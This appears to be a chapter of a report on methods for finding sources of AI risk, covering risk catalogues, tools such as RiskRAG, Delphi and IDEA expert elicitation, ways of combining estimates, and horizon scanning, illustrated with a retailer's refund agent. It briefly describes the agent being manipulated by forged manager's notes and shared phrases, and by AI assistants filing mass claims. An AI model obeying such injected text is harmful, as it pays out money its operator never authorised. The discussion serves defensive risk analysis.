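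Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. They mark a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if most of its authors work for one, so readers can see where a claim depends on a developer's own research. They describe their process but give no search terms or rules for including papers. Readers therefore can't repeat the search, as they can for the taxonomy, and have to trust that the many reviewers would have noticed an important omission.

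The report covers eight areas of risk, including criminal use of AI-generated content, cyberattacks, reliability and loss of control. For each, it describes what has changed in a year and where evidence is missing. The part on reliability is the most useful to the retailer. Bengio and colleagues point out that because agents act on their own, it is harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use. A retailer whose agent passed a trial with 200 invented customers should therefore keep checking it after launch.

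Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out privacy, bias, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. A retailer worried about leaks of customer addresses needs another source. One possibility is the *Preliminary Report* that the United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in July 2026, which also covers human rights and child safety.

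### Tools that propose risks

Several research teams have built tools that use language models to suggest risks, giving developers a starting point. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works while a developer writes the prompt for an AI application. A symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar with news articles relevant to the prompt, and uses and harms that a language model has proposed. The developer can then open another screen, the Harm Envisioner, to explore who might be affected and how.

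Two related tools have narrower purposes. AHA!, by Buçinca and colleagues, combines suggestions from language models and crowd workers, and presents possible harms through short stories. ExploreGen, by Herdel and colleagues, proposes uses for an AI system and estimates how the EU's AI Act would classify the risk of each.

RiskRAG draws mainly on model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model does and where it falls short. Of about 450,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies. Rao and colleagues kept the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections and added 649 incidents from a public database of AI failures.

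RiskRAG takes a description of a new model and finds the most similar model cards and incidents. A language model (GPT-4o in the paper's tests) rewrites the risks in a standard form, such as "violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data", and adapts them to the new model. RiskRAG then uses ExploreGen to generate four likely uses, links each risk to the uses it affects, and adds ways to reduce the risk. It ranks risks higher if they affect more uses or have already caused a real incident.

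To test the retrieval step, Rao and colleagues gave the tool only the descriptions of 215 popular models and compared its suggestions with the risks listed on those models' own cards. The tool they chose for the user studies recovered 75% of the listed risks when it drew on ten similar cards, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything on the card. This figure was low partly because the cards were incomplete. The team checked the ten most downloaded models by hand and found that most of the suggestions were relevant but missing from the original card.

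They then ran two user studies. In one, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring task, once with an ordinary model card and once with a RiskRAG report. Of these developers, 74% preferred the report. They rated its range of risks at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the card, but the two did not differ significantly in relevance to the task.

The other study asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models, first from short descriptions and then after reading about their risks. Three judges scored the participants' explanations, so these scores did not depend on what participants thought of the tool. With RiskRAG, developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them. Designers also named more risks, but the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Participants became less confident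 in their choices after reading about the risks, and their confidence fell further with RiskRAG.

These results are encouraging, but they show only that people write more careful explanations with RiskRAG than with an ordinary model card. Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the study could not show whether people chose better. It also did not compare the tool with a competent person who had a day to read.

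Another weakness of RiskRAG for the refund agent is that it starts from a description of the model, which would not mention that the retailer has no cap on refunds. Farsight starts from the application's prompt, so it is more likely to pick up the permission to pay refunds, if the retailer wrote it there.

### Letting a model do the reading

Language models can also do parts of a review. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract risks from the 2,672 cards and sort them into categories. In samples of 50, its results matched those of human readers 90% of the time for extraction and 84% for sorting. With so few cases, the true figure for sorting could be from about 72% to 92%. GPT-4o also sorted the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, where its results matched those of the human coders 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that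 fit two categories equally well.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But these tests cover only documents that have already reached the reviewers, so they do not measure how often a model would reject an important paper during screening. That mistake is more dangerous because nobody sees the paper again. The automatic method for removing duplicates was also only partly effective, and two of the researchers had to finish the job by hand. For now, it seems sensible to let a model extract and sort risks while people check a sample of the documents it rejects.

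### What published research misses

Publication takes time, and AI developers release new models every few weeks. The International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February, with evidence from before December. By 21 July, one newsletter issue, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), had reported new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. The delay is much longer in academic reviews. Of the 86 papers behind the taxonomy, 52 date from 2022 or earlier, so most of them probably predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that year.

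Review teams have tried to publish faster. Bengio's team released an interim update in October 2025, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes their view that AI was "advancing far too fast" for one report a year. The UN panel plans briefs on fast-moving topics. A better defence of published research is that findings about mechanisms go out of date more slowly than measurements. People trusted machines too much long before chatbots existed, and the threshold problem does not depend on which model the retailer uses, but the success rate of a given attack on a given model may be out of date within months. The retailer should record the date and model version next to any measurement, and repeat the search when it changes models.

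Reviewers can also miss research that isn't in English or is rarely cited. Uuk and colleagues accepted only documents in English, as did the MIT team. International panels help, since a member from Brazil or Japan may know local research, but their members can still cite mostly English papers. In their quick scan, Rao and colleagues treated citations of two unpublished papers as a sign of quality. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it disadvantages new papers and unfashionable topics. A simple remedy is to run one search sorted by date and others in the languages of the markets where the retailer operates.

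Reviews also reuse one another's sources. The MIT repository is a review of other people's lists, and four of the 86 papers in the taxonomy have "review" in their titles. Some researchers also contribute to several of these sources. Three of Uuk's co-authors (Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco) helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report, wrote one of the 86 papers and, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), co-chairs the UN panel.

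Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The findings may still be right, but three reviews reporting the same risk may all depend on one experiment. The retailer can cite the original study in its register and count it once.

Research that companies don't publish is the hardest gap to close. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information private. Public documents can also lack useful information. Of 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, Rao and colleagues found that about 85% contained nothing of substance, and most of those still had the unfilled template. Companies do publish some of what they know, and 12 of them issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, but reviewing a draft does not oblige a company to disclose its own test results.

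A large customer can demand those results before signing a contract, but a small retailer has little bargaining power. It may do better to ask engineers and researchers who have worked on similar systems.

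## Starting from expert judgement

Engineers and researchers who have worked on similar systems often know about failures that nobody wrote up. A fraud investigator at another shop may have seen customers share phrases that get a chatbot to pay out. She has no reason to publish this, and her employer would probably prefer she didn't. But she can explain it in a few minutes if the retailer asks her what could go wrong with a refund agent.

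### The case for asking

Some risks have no track record to study. AI has never helped a terrorist group to kill a million people, for example, and a government deciding how to guard against that can't wait for data. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes this as the usual setting for expert elicitation, where data are absent or uninformative but somebody has to make a critical decision. The reasoned opinion of people who know the field may then be the best evidence available. Officials who refuse to consult them still rely on judgement, either their own or that of whoever else is in the meeting.

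Unlike a catalogue, an expert can also ask questions. On hearing about the refund agent, the fraud investigator would probably ask whether there is a limit on what it can pay.

Experts make mistakes, some of them predictable. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues list several in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. People stay too close to the first number they see (anchoring), judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example (availability), feel surer than they should (overconfidence) and go along with the group (groupthink). They also interpret the same question in different ways. Each of the main procedures for questioning experts limits some of these problems but not others.

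### Surveys, interviews and meetings

The cheapest procedure is a one-shot survey, in which experts answer the same questions alone and an analyst combines their answers. This limits groupthink because nobody sees what a famous colleague wrote. However, an expert who misreads a question never finds out, and one who knows something important can't tell the others.

In an interview, the organiser asks one expert a few open questions and follows up on the answers. This helps clear up misunderstandings and lets the expert raise risks that aren't on the organiser's own list. The main danger is that the interviewer's questions steer the answers. If a retailer opens with "How worried are you about forged notes?", the expert will talk a lot about forged notes. The retailer should ask every expert the same open question first and save its own ideas for the end.

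A nominal group is a meeting in which members write down their ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. The silent start keeps the first or loudest speaker from setting the agenda, and the private vote makes it easier to disagree with the boss.

*Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* describes a similar process at a hospital that was introducing AI for breast screening. Two engineering students who had not worked on the project presented eight areas of risk, then asked hospital staff and experts to write down their thoughts before anyone spoke. The participants then shared and discussed their notes, and the researchers added five half-hour interviews to bring in outside views. Presenting the risk areas first probably steered people a little, but writing before speaking let junior staff record their worries before a senior radiologist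 could discourage them from doing so.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts exchange reasons without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment in which a group of experts answered a series of detailed questionnaires and received controlled feedback in between. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts were asked how many atomic bombs an attack on the United States would take.

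*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method: anonymous answers, feedback between rounds (usually as statistics), and a statistical score that represents the group's opinion.

Suppose the retailer wants to know the chance that forged documents will cost it more than £10,000 in the agent's first year. Each member of the panel sends the facilitator a percentage and a reason. The facilitator circulates all the answers without names, and members keep or change their own. The panel repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Members can't tell whether an estimate came from a tester or a professor, which limits deference to status, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

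The original method put some pressure on people with unusual views. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) invited members whose answers fell outside the interquartile range (the middle half of all answers) to defend or reconsider them. This can bring out a good reason that the others had missed, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Dalkey saw opinions converge strongly over successive rounds in most cases. This may be because members learned from one another, or because the outliers grew tired of writing defences.

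The best-known criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. He allowed one possible exception, for informal exercises meant to stimulate ideas. Looking for new risks is arguably such an exercise, so his criticism seems more damaging to a panel's probability estimates than to its list of risks.

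### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant that brings back discussion. It grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government. Hemming and colleagues explain how to run it.

In the first stage, members check what each question means, look for evidence and answer privately. For a quantity, such as the number of forged documents in the next 1,000 refund requests, they give four numbers in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first discourages people from settling on a best guess and then adding a small margin on either side, and stating a confidence level also reduces overconfidence. For the probability of a single event, members skip the confidence question because few people can say how sure they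 are of a probability.

The analyst then converts everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose one member gives a lower limit of 4, an upper limit of 22 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence, and the analyst wants 80% ranges. The analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 10 − 6 × 80/60 = 2 and the upper limit becomes 10 + 12 × 80/60 = 26. If the member thinks the new range is too wide, she can change it in the second round.

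Members next see a chart of all the answers under code names and discuss them by email, by phone or in person. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true number high or low. Members don't have to agree, because the purpose is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

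Like Delphi, the protocol limits groupthink by keeping estimates private, and discussion clears up ambiguous wording better than written comments can. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until after the first round so that members don't anchor on it. But the protocol is for estimating numbers, so it helps find new risks only if someone asks what could push a number up and gets a surprising answer.

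No procedure is generally accepted as the best. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, found no prescriptive guidance on which to use for healthcare decisions and compared five, including IDEA and a modified Delphi. For the retailer, a nominal group of its own staff and a few interviews with outsiders would probably be enough.

### Choosing the panel

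Organisers usually pick experts by reputation, but Hemming and colleagues report that experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have that information. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend inviting anyone who can understand the questions and working hard to vary the group's backgrounds, ages and training. They aim for 10 to 20 people, since adding members beyond about 6 to 12 improves the group's estimates only slightly.

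That advice on size concerns the accuracy of an average. When the aim is to discover risks, adding one person from an unrepresented trade may help more than adding ten from the same university department. The retailer's panel should include someone who handles disputed payments and someone who has tried to break AI agents, even if neither has published anything.

Many organisers recruit experts by asking the first ones to suggest others. This is quick, but people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do. Volunteers introduce a different bias, because people who are worried about a risk have more reason to answer a survey about it. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an engineer's contract with an AI company may forbid her to discuss the most useful thing she knows, even anonymously.

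In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. They tested a cheaper option in which language models play the experts and the facilitator. Each simulated expert receives a different professional persona, gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary and revises its estimate.

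In one test, panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often various AI agents succeeded at cybersecurity tasks. Their estimates were typically off by about five percentage points, and newer models may do better. But the panels could see the other agents' results, and when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the estimates were useless on two of the three sets of tasks.

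Such a panel could be a good way to try out the questions before putting them to human experts. In one comparison with a human panel, Lorenz and Fritz found an ambiguity in the question by reading the models' written reasons, and corrected it. A model panel is a weaker substitute when the retailer wants information that nobody has published, because the models learned largely from published text.

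### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest exercise of this kind on AI risk took place in late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

The team recruited participants from its own database, through nominations by other participants, through a public self-nomination form, and through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 163 took part. The other 109 participants presumably came through the form and the networks.

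MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies among the participants. Of those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities, the largest group. Only nine people came from frontier AI companies, the organisations most likely to hold unpublished test results.

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved effort but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

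Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, considering the five years to 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined the levels for ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and damage to infrastructure. Two of the ten areas are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
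| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An expert who gives the five levels 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Her average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.25.

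Each expert did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The next table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

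| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
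| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

Only 0.05 points separate the top five, so their order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have pictured different policies.

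These probabilities are alarming, but "catastrophic" covers more than sudden disasters. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well for most people. Another argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would reach $100 billion over the five years. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 10% chance that many ordinary losses add up to a very large sum. Saeri and colleagues also warn against taking the 18 figures to mean a high chance of at least one catastrophe, since they didn't ask about that and the risks are probably linked.

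Comparisons between risks are shaky too, because different experts rated each one. Only 34 said they knew about environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists worry most about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, part of the difference between two risks' ratings may come from who rated them. All the experts did choose from the whole list when naming up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

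The experts also rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed most about cases at the extremes of the scale and much less about those in the middle.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel members are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, while two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. The scale also failed for one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems, because none of its ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI. The team told experts to adapt the column on human rights, but many found this hard. The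 team left the results out of its charts and asked readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

### Ranking a list and adding to it

The study's biggest limit as a way to find sources of risk is that experts could not add a risk outside the 24 categories for the others to rate. The question about top concerns also offered only those 24. This design suits the study's purpose, which was to set priorities, but a company that uses the results to look for risks will find only the MIT categories and the experts' ratings of them.

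The experts' written comments contain more that is new. In a comment on discrimination, one panellist asked for the list of affected people to include those who are refused a loan or a job because of a biased system that someone else is using. The list had a category for people "indirectly affected" by AI, but a rejected borrower is affected directly. The survey gave the panel no way to add a type and rate it, and the published results still have the original seven types.

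In another comment relevant to the refund agent, the panellist wrote that language models process all prompts identically, whether they come from the administrator or the user, so protection has to come from outside the model. That would help explain why a forged manager's note can work, and why a cap in the payment system is a better defence than a stern instruction to the agent. The retailer could not have learned this from a rating of 4 out of 5 for "security vulnerabilities".

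In other Delphi studies, the panel wrote the list. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, the researchers started with open questions about the opportunities, challenges and risks of AI. They merged similar answers, tidied the wording and grouped the results by theme. The experts then chose the three most important risks in the second round. In *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*, a panel of medical journal editors could raise as many issues as they liked, with no prepared statements to react to. Two researchers sorted the answers before the rating rounds.

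A compromise is to start from a list and let the panel change it. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* took its initial items from a literature review, then added or reworded some in response to the experts' first-round suggestions. It marks these with an asterisk, so readers can see what the panel contributed. The first round had 23 experts and the final round had 27, so at least four people voted on a list they had no chance to extend. Asking the experts in every round what was missing would have fixed this.

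Answers to open questions are slow to sort, and organisers can lose a new idea when they merge it with a familiar one. If the fraud investigator writes "customers share working phrases in private groups", a tired coder might file it under "fraud" and delete the detail that made it useful. Ranking can also hide new ideas, because a risk that only one member has seen will rarely make anyone else's top three. The retailer should therefore copy every distinct suggestion into a working list before it asks anyone to rank them.

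It should also put the open question before the checklist, because people who have just read 24 headings tend to think in those headings. The question could be "How could this agent pay money it shouldn't, or keep money it owes?" The facilitator can then work backwards from each answer. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method for this, which means drawing a diagram from a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" After two or three rounds, somebody will probably mention the missing refund cap.

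### Combining estimates when one expert disagrees

Once the panel has a list, the organisers usually want one number per risk. Suppose five experts put the chance that forged documents will cost the retailer more than £10,000 in a year at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine these estimates.

The mean is the sum divided by five, or 16.4%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.020, 0.053, 0.053, 0.111 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.099. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.099/1.099, or about 9%.

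The choice matters most for the person who said 60%. The next table keeps the other four answers fixed and changes only hers.

| Her estimate | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 16.4% | 5% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 5% | 12.4% |

The median doesn't depend on how far her estimate is from the others. This protects the result from a typing error or a crank, but it also hides the view of somebody who has seen something new. Her estimate raises the mean a lot, but a reader who sees only "16.4%" can't tell that four people think the risk is small and one thinks it is more likely than not. If the retailer believes that each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use.

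The geometric mean of odds falls in between in this example, but it is very sensitive to low answers. If the person who said 2% had said 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 16.4% to 16.0%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9% to 3.3%. A single answer of zero would bring it down to zero, so one overconfident sceptic can cancel out a warning from the others.

Studies differ in how they combine expert estimates. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for skewed estimates. Hemming and colleagues average the answers and remove an outlier only if it is clearly impossible. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' probabilities of catastrophe and report that the experts disagreed sharply. If 80 experts out of 100 say 3% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 12.4%, which is over the 10% line even though most of the panel is far below it. Readers can't tell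 from the published averages how many of the 18 risks fit this pattern.

A lone dissenter is often wrong. Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member answered 0.5 or less, and the dissenter's answer was so high that it raised the mean to 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the dissenter, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14, so the first-round median would have been much closer than the first-round mean.

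No formula can distinguish that member from the fraud investigator, because their estimates look the same on a chart, so the facilitator has to ask for the reason. If the person who said 60% mistakenly thought the agent also answered the telephone, asking lets her correct her estimate. If she has seen the trick spreading on a forum, that evidence matters more than any average, and the retailer should record her reason beside the combined figure in its risk register and send someone to check the forum.

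## Starting from early signs of change

The retailer learned about the forum only because one of its five experts happened to read it. Horizon scanning makes such reading part of somebody's job. Scanners look for weak signals of change and pass on the few that seem to deserve attention.

### Why watch for early signs

Catalogues, published research and expert panels depend on what people already know or believe, and AI can change faster than anyone updates these sources. The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years to develop. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered that far too long. The ITU sees a similar weakness in testing, because testers have to anticipate a risk before they can check for it.

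An early warning also gives people time to fix a problem while it is still cheap to fix. Suppose one of the retailer's staff spends two hours a week scanning, at £25 an hour, or £2,600 a year. The forged notes would have cost £30,000, so the scanning pays for itself if it has about a 9% chance each year of catching a problem of that size in time, even if the scanner is wrong about most signals.

### Weak signals, from business strategy to government

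The business strategist Igor Ansoff introduced the idea of weak signals to management in a 1975 article on strategic surprise. The oil crisis of 1973 had caught large companies unprepared, even though forecasts were public and some managers had copies on their desks. Ansoff thought that planners tend to wait for information precise enough to put into a plan, which leaves them little time to act. He suggested that a company should match its response to how much it knows. If it has only a vague sense of threat, it can watch more closely. Once it knows where the threat comes from, it can make itself more flexible, and it can leave the detailed plan until the threat is clear.

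Governments later set up their own scanning programmes, including Singapore's and Britain's in the 2000s. A 2013 review of the British government's scanning recommended writing shorter reports and finding champions among the people who would use the reports in strategic decisions.

CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, separates exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. People do the first to find early signals of something new, and the second to find more signals about an issue they have already picked out. The retailer is doing exploratory scanning if it reads the forum with no particular trick in mind, and issue-centred scanning if it counts how many posts mention forged notes each month.

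### Following one signal through the steps

A scan usually involves setting a scope, choosing sources and collecting signals, then filtering, interpreting and scoring them before giving the results to someone who can act. An invented example shows how these steps can lead from an odd observation to an identified source of risk.

The retailer sets the scope by asking, "What could change in the next two years in how people claim refunds from AI agents?" A narrow question helps. Scanners for the US Forest Service started with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial run that this was far too broad, and settled on forests. The question also affects whether scanners look for harms at all. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* looked for beneficial uses of AI and identified 21, with possible harms as a secondary subject.

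The retailer chooses the trade press, new papers on the security of AI agents, two forums where shoppers swap tips, and its own chat logs as its sources. It uses a mix because a new trick will probably appear on a forum long before it appears in a paper. Staff record each signal on a card with the date, what they saw and why it might matter.

One Monday, an employee writes a card about 11 chats in which the customer answered every question within a second, in nearly identical polite wording. She checks and rules out the obvious explanation, that the retailer's engineers were running a test. After reading two other cards, she thinks customers may be starting to send AI assistants to deal with the refund agent. One card is about a new shopping assistant that offers to recover money its users are owed, and the other is about a forum member whose assistant won six partial refunds in one night.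 She also notes that a single fraudster could be running a script.

The team scores the signal highly because it is new and could affect every order. They can now describe it in the terms of the risk register:

| Part of the risk | Description |
|---|---|
| Risk source | The agent has no limit on the number of claims per customer, because claiming used to take people ten minutes of typing |
| Event | Assistants file small claims on many orders, day and night, and the agent pays those that sound plausible |
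| Consequence | If assistants win £4 on 5% of 20,000 monthly orders, the retailer loses £4,000 a month |

The 5% is a guess that the analysts will have to improve later. But the retailer now has something it can change, which it didn't have with "strange chats" alone. The team gives the entry to the payments manager, who agrees to limit claims per customer if there are more than 50 such chats in any week.

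### How the Cambridge scans choose 15 issues

Scoring is the hardest step to do fairly, since people like their own ideas and tire of reading other people's. Since 2009, the conservation scientist William Sutherland, of the University of Cambridge, has led annual scans that deal with both problems. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth scan, which used a modified Delphi process.

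The 26 panel members consulted about 700 people, then each submitted two to five issues that could affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. The organisers removed six of the 96 issues as outside the scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88. Each member privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and likely impact. Because people tire during a long scoring session, the organisers sent out the list in three different orders.

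They then converted each member's scores into ranks, so a generous scorer had no more influence than a harsh one. For example, if one member gives three issues 900, 850 and 800, and another gives them 400, 100 and 10, both have ranked them first, second and third.

Members also said whether they had heard of each issue. If more than 55% had, the organisers counted it as too well known, although any member could argue for keeping it. Three issues exceeded that threshold, and one of them was kept. The panel took 35 issues to a workshop in September 2025. Before the workshop, each member investigated four or five issues that other people had submitted, so that nobody was the only judge of their own idea. Members scored each issue again after discussing it, and the 15 issues with the best median ranks went into the published list.

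Three of the 15 involved AI: small models that run on cheap, low-power chips in remote places, faster chips that use light instead of electricity, and computer simulations of real systems ("digital twins"). Sutherland and colleagues thank outsiders for suggesting five of the 15, so consulting widely affected the result.

The organisers also found that submitters had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. The panel examined these more closely, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are too few to show much about how well AI can scan, but organisers who accept many AI-written suggestions may mostly receive ideas that other people have already published.

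A retailer could copy this procedure with six people and 20 signals. To avoid groupthink, CSER also suggests secretly asking one or two members to criticise any consensus that starts to form.

### Letting software collect the signals

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* used a panel of people and compares this approach with automated searches. Automated searches are systematic and cover far more text than a panel can read, but somebody has to choose the keywords carefully and filter the results. People can find information that is not yet online and spot issues that have no established name to search for.

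The Australian government uses a mixed system of software and people to detect biosecurity risks. The software collects news, research and social media posts, and registered users promote the items that matter. The software found a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Analysts then found that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and identified second-hand equipment as the source of the risk. Australia responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

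Similar tools can search papers and patents for signs that a technology is becoming established, such as researchers starting to abbreviate its name. This could work well for AI because so much of the evidence is public text. The retailer could set an alert for "refund bot", for example, but it would have missed the shopping assistants because its staff didn't yet know what to call them. Language models should reduce this problem because they can also match text by meaning. Someone would still have to check the results, and neither approach can find what AI companies keep private.

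### Scanning, forecasting and scenario writing

Scanning is easy to confuse with forecasting and scenario writing. CSER describes forecasting as making predictions from past and present data, whereas scanning is part of foresight, which explores a range of possible futures. In scenario writing, also a form of foresight, people describe one of those futures in enough detail to think through what they would do.

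| Activity | Question | What the retailer might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | What might be changing? | "Customers may be starting to use AI assistants to claim refunds" |
| Forecasting | How likely is it, and by when? | "There is a 30% chance that assistants will file a tenth of our claims by the end of 2027" |
| Scenario writing | What would we do if it happened? | An account of a Christmas week in which assistants file half the claims and the courier's records are wrong |

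Forecasters need a question before they can estimate anything, and scanning is one way to find it. Scenarios can be useful even when nobody can put a sensible probability on them. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists four possible paths from that report for AI progress up to 2030: it could plateau, slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically. A government can prepare for all four without knowing which to expect.

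The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on forecasting. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They also recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. Extrapolation works for a trend that continues, such as models getting better at writing code, but it is much less useful for something that has barely begun, because there is no trend to extend.

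### The United Nations scan

The UN Secretary-General has had a Scientific Advisory Board since 2023, and scanning is one of its four areas of work. The board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) draws on 192 scientists and technologists, including experts from its 11 affiliated scientific networks. They considered where science and technology would affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years. The board says the result is meant to help the UN prepare and is not a prediction.

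Its main message about AI is that separate tools are turning into infrastructure. Governments, hospitals and researchers are moving from experimenting with AI to relying on it routinely, which raises questions about who is accountable and who has the skills to oversee it. The board considers the dominant source of risk to be gaps in governance, including slow regulation, opaque systems and unequal access. This broad description is probably right, but a company has to work out what it means for its own business. For the retailer, it might mean that the courier, the bank and the shop will soon all rely on AI models, so a fault in one model could affect every stage of a refund.

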